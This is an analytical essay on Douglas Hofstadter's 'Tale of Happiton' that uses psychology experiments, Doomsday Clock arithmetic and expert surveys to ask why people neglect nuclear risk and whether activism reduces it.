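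Another psychiatrist, Jerome Frank, thought the main obstacle was "simply a feeling of helplessness" rather than apathy or terror. The history of the freeze campaign supports him. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article, the campaign attracted millions of new activists in 1982 because it offered credible hope, but by 1985 many had lost faith in it, and some had given up activism altogether. If terror had paralyzed these people, a plausible plan shouldn't have been enough to make them act. A listener who interrupted one of the movement's standard speeches about the effects of a bomb made the same point: "We know all that, but what can we do?" Terror and helplessness can also reinforce each other, as the article acknowledges, because people who feel powerless try not to think about the danger.

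Everyone in Happiton knows what to do, but Hoople and Hazelthorn are discouraged anyway, and Kathi is discouraged because so few others are writing. None of them seems numb in Lifton's sense. Hofstadter never shows the townspeople struggling to control their terror, and their jokes about the demon could come from suppressed fear or from boredom.

The psychologist Paul Slovic uses "psychic numbing" for something closer to Hofstadter's number numbness. In his account, people's feelings don't grow in proportion to the number of victims, even when they aren't hiding from their fear. FlowingData's *Decision making with big numbers we can't really see* (2016) quotes a passage in which Slovic cites the biochemist Albert Szent-Györgyi on nuclear war. Szent-Györgyi said he would risk his life for one suffering man, yet could talk impersonally about the destruction of whole cities. He said he was "unable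 to multiply one man's suffering by a hundred million".

Slovic's idea applies to Happiton even though the people deciding whether to write cards are possible victims themselves. The best reason to write a card is that it helps everyone else in town. Decent people might miss this if they can't multiply the benefit to one person by the number of people helped, even if they picture their own deaths clearly.

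The experimental evidence that one victim moves people more than many do is mixed. In *Sympathy and Callousness* (2007), Small, Loewenstein and Slovic gave people $5 and a chance to donate some of it to a charity. Those who read about one hungry girl in Mali gave $2.38 on average, while those who read statistics about millions of hungry people gave $1.14. Maier, Wong and Feldman repeated the study with about a thousand people in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect* (2023) and found no such difference. Their participants made only hypothetical donations, which may have weakened the effect, but the result still counts against the claim that one victim moves people more. The participants offered about as much for one child as for millions, which is consistent with the claim that matters for Happiton, that large numbers add little.

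### The smoke-filled room

In all these explanations, the cause lies inside each person's head. The psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley studied how the people around us affect whether we act. In *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), they had male students fill out a questionnaire in a small room while smoke began to pour in through a vent. Of 24 students who were alone, 18 reported the smoke within six minutes. Ten others each sat with two actors who glanced at the smoke, shrugged and went on writing, and only one of the ten reported it. When three participants sat together, somebody reported the smoke in only three of eight groups. If each student had been as likely to report it as a student who was alone, almost every group would have done so.

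Latané and Darley argued that people who aren't sure whether they are in danger look to see how others react, but the others are also looking around while trying to appear calm, so each person takes the others' calm as a sign that nothing is wrong. Students who stayed in their seats decided that the smoke was steam or vapor from the air conditioning. Three-quarters of the students who were alone acted, though they had no better imaginations than the rest.

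Much of Happiton's summer resembles that room. The barbecues, parades and lawn mowing that trouble Andrea show residents that their neighbors are calm, and each family that lights its grill gives the others more reason to think this is a normal year. Kathi gives up partly because, as she tells Andrea, "practically nobody" is helping. Similarly, Fiske found that American antinuclear activists in the 1980s felt they had the support of family, friends and role models.

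But Latané and Darley's smoke experiment doesn't match Happiton perfectly. Their students could tell themselves that the smoke was harmless, while the sewer department has confirmed that the pipes under Happiton are real. The town was also alarmed at first, and in June everyone in the barbershop agreed that the news was a shock. But the men there didn't see anyone do anything about it. Hazelthorn promised to raise the matter on Tuesday, then went fishing. His neighbors could learn from him that a sensible man may be alarmed by the demon and still keep his weekend plans. The experiment doesn't directly test whether people learn this from each other, but this explanation fits people who believe in the danger better than the idea that they have mistaken it for something harmless.

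One small group in the story behaves differently. Wally Thurston recruits a few other children, and they spend an hour writing cards every day after school. Nothing suggests that they picture the gas more vividly than Andrea's friends do, but each of them can see somebody else writing.

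## How well does the story fit nuclear war and other threats to humanity?

In the postscript, Hofstadter argues that it makes sense to describe the danger of nuclear war as a probability per year, even though nobody throws dice to decide whether one will start. Wars grow out of events that no one can foresee, such as a failed harvest in the Soviet Union, a terrorist group building a bomb, or a sudden fight between Britain and Argentina over the Falkland Islands. He says such events might as well be random to anyone less than omniscient.

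This is a good defense of using a probability, but it doesn't justify using the same one every hour. In Happiton each throw is as dangerous as the last, whereas much of the danger of nuclear war probably falls in a few weeks like those of the Cuban missile crisis. An annual risk averages those weeks with the quiet years. It helps people decide how much effort the problem deserves, but it is a poor guide to how safe they are this month.

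### The Wald number

Hofstadter called the yearly probability of nuclear war the "Wald number". He remembered reading that the "famous geneticist George Wald" put it at 2%, but he didn't know how Wald had arrived at the figure. Wald was actually a Harvard biologist who had won a Nobel Prize for his work on vision. In *A Generation in Search of a Future*, a speech at an antiwar teach-in at MIT, Wald (1969) said he had asked "a distinguished professor of government at Harvard" about the chance of full-scale nuclear war. The professor answered "comfortably" that it was 2% per year, provided the situation stayed about as it was. Wald calculated that this meant one chance in three by 1990 and about an even chance by 2000.

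Hofstadter's own guess was about 5%, followed by "But who can say?" To turn the Doomsday Clock into a Wald number, he matched the settings he knew with his best guesses and found a formula that roughly fitted them:

W = 20/B

In Hofstadter's formula, B is the number of minutes to midnight and W is the annual risk in percent, so ten minutes means 2% and one minute means 20%. His own guess of 5% doesn't quite match the formula. The clock stood at three minutes when he wrote the postscript, and his table gives 7% for that setting. A risk of 5% corresponds to four minutes, the clock's setting in June 1983.

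In January 2026 the Science and Security Board, the expert panel that sets the clock each year, moved the hand to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest it has ever been (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *It is now 85 seconds to midnight*, 2026). It was still there on 29 November, according to Angus, *85 Seconds to Disaster* (2026). That makes B 1.42 and W about 14%, well above Happiton's 8.4%.

Nobody should take this figure literally, because Hofstadter fitted the formula to his own guesses and it can't contain more information than they did. The clock is also a poor measure of danger. Martyl Langsdorf, the artist who drew it in 1947, placed the hand where "it suited my eye", according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The Doomsday Clock Through Time*. Angus notes that the clock stood at seven minutes during the Cuban missile crisis, not at two as Hofstadter recalled. At that setting,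 the formula would put the risk at under 3% in one of the most dangerous years on record. The board now also considers climate change, biological threats and artificial intelligence, so B no longer measures nuclear danger alone. Applied to every setting from 1985 to 2026, the formula gives the world only about one chance in ten of having avoided nuclear war.

### Recent estimates

The largest survey of specialists gives much lower numbers. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) asked for the chance that nuclear weapons will kill at least ten million people before 2045. The median answer was 5% among 110 experts and 1% among 41 "superforecasters", people with a strong record of accurate predictions. A sample of the American public said 10%. The experts' figure is about 0.25% a year, which would put the clock's hand 80 minutes before midnight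 on Hofstadter's scale.

Williams and colleagues also list older surveys, including one that Senator Richard Lugar's office ran in 2005, in which 79 security experts gave a nuclear attack a 20% chance within ten years. In 2026, the physicist David Gross gave the same number as Wald. In Scientific American's *Nuclear war may keep humanity from finding a ‘theory of everything’*, he put the chance of nuclear war at 2% a year and called this conservative. He told his interviewer, a father of two boys, that the boys' "mean lifetime" might be 35 years. That figure is the half-life, the time after which the chance of having escaped war falls to a half. The average wait at 2% a year is 50 years.

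The last column of the table gives the chance of getting from 1985 to 2026 without the event if the annual risk had stayed constant.

| Estimate | Event | Annual risk | Chance of 41 years without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| W = 20/B, 2026 | Nuclear war | 14% | 0.2% |
| Hofstadter, about 1985 | Nuclear war | 5% | 12% |
| Lugar survey, 2005 | Nuclear attack | 2.2% | 40% |
| Wald's professor, 1969, and Gross, 2026 | Nuclear war | 2% | 44% |
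| US public, 2024 | Ten million deaths | 0.5% | 81% |
| Experts, 2024 | Ten million deaths | 0.25% | 90% |
| Superforecasters, 2024 | Ten million deaths | 0.05% | 98% |

At Hofstadter's 5% a year, the chance of surviving the 41 years since 1985 would be about 12%, so our survival is evidence against his figure but doesn't refute it. Someone who found 2% and 5% equally believable in 1985 should now be about 78% confident in 2%. But the risk surely changed over time, so 5% could have been right for 1985 and too high for 1995. Survival is weaker evidence for choosing between 2% and 0.25%, because it would be unsurprising at either rate. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists uses similar reasoning to argue that the risk can't be much above 10% a year, and puts the lower limit at 0.1%.

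Even that range may understate the disagreement. In March 2022, eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying in London from a Russian nuclear weapon in the following month, and their answers ran from one in 5,000 to one in 20 billion (Kwong, Bartoux and Acton, 2025, *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks*). In their own workshops, Kwong and colleagues found that experts disagreed about how wars escalate, which better forecasting methods would not resolve. Opinion also shifts quickly. Aylward, Engelke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 447 specialists in late 2025 for *Welcome to 2036*. They found that 78% expected no use of nuclear weapons within ten years, up from 52% a year earlier, but the Doomsday Clock moved closer to midnight weeks after the survey.

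Hofstadter wanted Happiton's annual risk to match the real one. If the experts are right, he made it more than thirty times too high. His case for action doesn't depend on the higher figure, however, because a 0.25% annual chance of ten million deaths amounts to 25,000 deaths a year on average, more than the population of Happiton.

### Do the postcards work?

Hofstadter admits two differences between the story and the real world. One is that everybody in Happiton knows what helps, whereas his critics said that working for a freeze on nuclear weapons might do nothing or even cause harm. He replies that postcards don't guarantee anything either and only change the odds. Wally's pencil might stir the air in a way that makes all five dice land on 7. People still go to the grocery store, though the trip can also end in death. He concludes that those who warn that action may backfire are "in effect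 counseling paralysis".

This reply conflates two kinds of doubt. A stir of the air is as likely to spoil five 7s as to produce them, so those effects cancel out and leave the card's known benefit. But supporters of nuclear deterrence, the policy of preventing an attack by threatening to retaliate, had a specific reason to expect harm from a freeze. President Reagan called it "a very dangerous fraud" in March 1983, and argued that it would reward the Soviet Union for its buildup and remove its reason to negotiate reductions. If he was right, the freeze campaign's postcards, unlike those in Happiton, were increasing the risk of disaster.

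A 1960 Bill Mauldin cartoon, which Hofstadter printed in the chapter before the story, illustrates this better. It shows two men, each holding the rope that keeps a blade from falling on the other's neck. If either lets go, the other man dies and drops his own rope, which kills the first man too. Both would be better off without the ropes, but neither can safely let go, and nobody in Happiton faces a choice like that.

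Hofstadter's reply is stronger when put in numbers. He guessed that his own letters, meetings, donations and lectures might reduce the odds of a holocaust by a factor of 1.0000001. If the risk is 5% a year, that removes five chances in a billion. Wald gave fifty million as a conservative estimate of American deaths in a major attack, so Hofstadter's efforts would save a quarter of a life each year on average. Even if he thought there was only a 60% chance that they helped and a 40% chance that they did equal harm, they would still save a twentieth of a life on average. That is about two years for someone with 40 left, far more time than he could have spent on them. Doubt about whether his efforts help or harm isn't a reason to do nothing unless the two are almost equally likely.

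But the same calculation gives a supporter of deterrence as much reason to campaign against the freeze. Hofstadter partly concedes this, since he exempts from his complaint anyone who believes in working *for* the arms race. If both sides write, their postcards cancel out. Finding out which side is right could then be more useful than another hour of writing.

Some proposals provoke less disagreement. The median expert surveyed by Williams and colleagues estimated that a secure communications network for leaders in a crisis would cut the risk of catastrophe by 25%, that reviews of how each country might launch by accident or mistake would cut it by 20%, and that six such policies together would halve it. Bolder ideas did worse. Respondents thought a promise never to use nuclear weapons first would matter relatively little, according to the abstract of the Belfer Center's *Risk of large-scale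 nuclear war*.

Even so, nobody knows what these remedies are worth to within a factor of fifty, whereas the demon's letter told the people of Happiton how much their postcards would help. The median expert thought that $500 million of funding would raise the chance of the reviews from 15% to 30%. Multiplying the experts' answers together gives about 15,000 lives saved, at $33,000 each. The superforecasters' answers give about 300, at $1.7 million each.

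### Five percent of adults

The other difference Hofstadter admits is that not everyone will act. He had all 20,000 people in Happiton in mind, including children, but in the United States he hoped that 5% of adults would act, for an average of fifteen minutes a day. He believed that this would bring "a kind of turning point", because a vocal minority of that size can be remarkably visible and influential.

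By the demon's formula, 5% would achieve very little. If a thousand people in Happiton wrote for fifteen minutes a day, the annual risk would fall from 8.4% to 8.1%. But each postcard only adds to the total, while activists can also persuade other people and frighten politicians. Hofstadter's estimate can be right only if each activist does far more good than a postcard writer, and his other guess implies roughly the right amount. The United States had about 170 million adults, so 5% was 8.5 million people. If each of them reduced the odds by his factor of 1.0000001, the annual risk would fall from 5% to about 2%. His guesses are therefore consistent with each other, but he offers no evidence for either, and a professor who lectures and publishes is hardly a typical activist.

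The nuclear freeze movement came closest to testing them. It asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. On June 12, 1982, about a million people marched to New York's Central Park to support it, the largest political demonstration in American history at the time. That autumn, ten states held referendums on a freeze, and voters approved it in all but Arizona. The House of Representatives passed a weakened freeze resolution in May 1983, but the Senate did not, and in 1984 Reagan won 49 states.

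Hofstadter dated his story a year after the march, which drew a million people. Wally Thurston's campaign had no comparable turnout, so the portrait of an idle town is unfair to many Americans. It is still partly accurate, because the marchers were only 0.6% of American adults. If each gave eight hours that day, together they supplied less than four days of the effort Hofstadter was asking for. The movement was unusually large, but most Americans did nothing about nuclear war, as Fiske concluded from her review of the research.

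Historians disagree about what the movement achieved. Lawrence Wittner, in *Toward Nuclear Abolition* (2003), credits it and its European counterparts with pushing Reagan toward arms control. Paul Lettow, in *Ronald Reagan and His Quest to Abolish Nuclear Weapons* (2005), traces the change to Reagan's own long-standing wish to abolish nuclear weapons. Others give most of the credit to the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists says that the two leaders made the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles a reality but that public opposition in Western Europe inspired it. Even by Wittner's account, the movement never reached Hofstadter's 5%, so its record can't show whether reaching it would have been a turning point. The record does suggest that a smaller effort may have helped, as even a few postcards do in Happiton.

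### A danger with supporters

The demon is an outsider, a difference from nuclear war that Hofstadter doesn't discuss and that may matter more than the two he admits. It has no friends in Happiton, and nobody in town earns a living from the dice or feels safer because of them. People build nuclear weapons on purpose, and many of them believe their country's survival depends on the weapons. Of the specialists in the survey by Aylward and colleagues, 85% expected at least one more country or territory to acquire nuclear weapons by 2036. Anyone who campaigns against the arsenals has to defeat or persuade the people who want them, whereas Andrea only has to get her neighbors to sit down and write.

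The demons in Dwaynesville and New Athens also leave Happiton alone, and Happiton's postcards don't alarm Dwaynesville. But countries do alarm each other, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists warns that a planned American missile shield will probably start a new arms race in space. Nuclear war therefore poses two dilemmas, one among citizens over who will do the work of preventing it, and another among governments over who will disarm. The story contains only the first, although Hofstadter understood the second and called the standoff between the superpowers "colossally blockheaded" when introducing this part of his book.

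A danger that people have made is easier to deal with, in one respect, than the one in Happiton. Postcards can't remove the machine from the belfry, and each card works for only one day. Treaties can last for decades and can require countries to destroy their weapons, as the 1987 treaty did with a whole class of missiles. But treaties can also lapse, and in January 2026 the last major limit on American and Russian strategic weapons was about to expire.

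### Does the exact threat matter?

Hofstadter writes that it "doesn't much matter" what the threat to Happiton stands for, as long as people do something. He may be right as far as inaction goes, since people could carry on with their daily lives in the face of climate change, a pandemic or a hostile neighbor. But these threats differ in how much a citizen can do about them and in how likely they are to kill everyone, as the gas in the story would.

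Forecasters think that nuclear war would probably leave survivors. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk* reports that experts in a 2022 tournament put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 at 8% and of extinction through nuclear war at 0.55%. Superforecasters put them at 4% and 0.074%. For all threats together, *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports expert estimates of 20% for catastrophe and 6% for extinction. These medians come from different groups, so the comparison is rough, but nuclear war makes up about two-fifths of the experts' estimated risk of catastrophe and only about a tenth of their estimated risk of extinction. A reader who wants to prevent as many deaths as possible this decade could therefore reasonably choose a different cause from one who wants to prevent extinction.

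Most people don't draw this distinction. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) adapted a thought experiment of Parfit's for about 2,500 people in Britain and the United States. They described three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Parfit argued that the step from near-extinction to extinction is the greater loss, because it also takes away everything later generations would have had. In the basic version, fewer than a quarter of participants agreed. Many more did when the question was about zebras, and most did when told that any survivors would go on to build a utopia. Participants apparently thought first of the people who would die. "The Tale of Happiton" invites the same response, since it never mentions the generations who would have lived in the town.

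Concern about nuclear war has grown, but that does not mean people give the danger priority. Williams and colleagues report that in February 2022, days after Russia invaded Ukraine, 34% of American adults thought a nuclear war was likely within ten years. Two years later, 67% did. Gross told Scientific American that when he asks young physicists for their five greatest worries, as he often does, climate change usually comes first, followed by such things as tenure and inflation, and nobody mentions nuclear war. The specialists surveyed by Aylward and colleagues in late 2025 did rank a war between major powers first, with 30% calling it the biggest threat to global prosperity, while 14% named job losses and disruption from technologies such as AI. None of these figures measures what people did about the danger. *AI for peace* (Diaz-Maurin, 2026) reports that Nobel laureates meeting at the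 Vatican in July 2026 urged leaders to halt the arms races in nuclear weapons and AI, and called on the public to mobilize.

Writers on existential risk have made little use of Happiton. The clearest example of its use comes from the essayist Gwern Branwen, who put the story online with two of Hofstadter's chapters on cooperation. His introduction connects them with existential risk and with later theories of how agents who reason alike should choose. Those theories draw more on Hofstadter's idea of superrationality than on the postcards in the story.

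Hofstadter came to fear a different threat, artificial intelligence. In 2006 he doubted that machines would surpass people in the foreseeable future. In a 2023 interview he said that progress in AI had made some of his core beliefs collapse, and that humans might soon be eclipsed by something "far more intelligent" that "will become incomprehensible to us". He said he thought about this practically every day and found it depressing. He felt the concern that, by his account, most of Happiton lacked, but he had no letter explaining what to write or how much each card would help.
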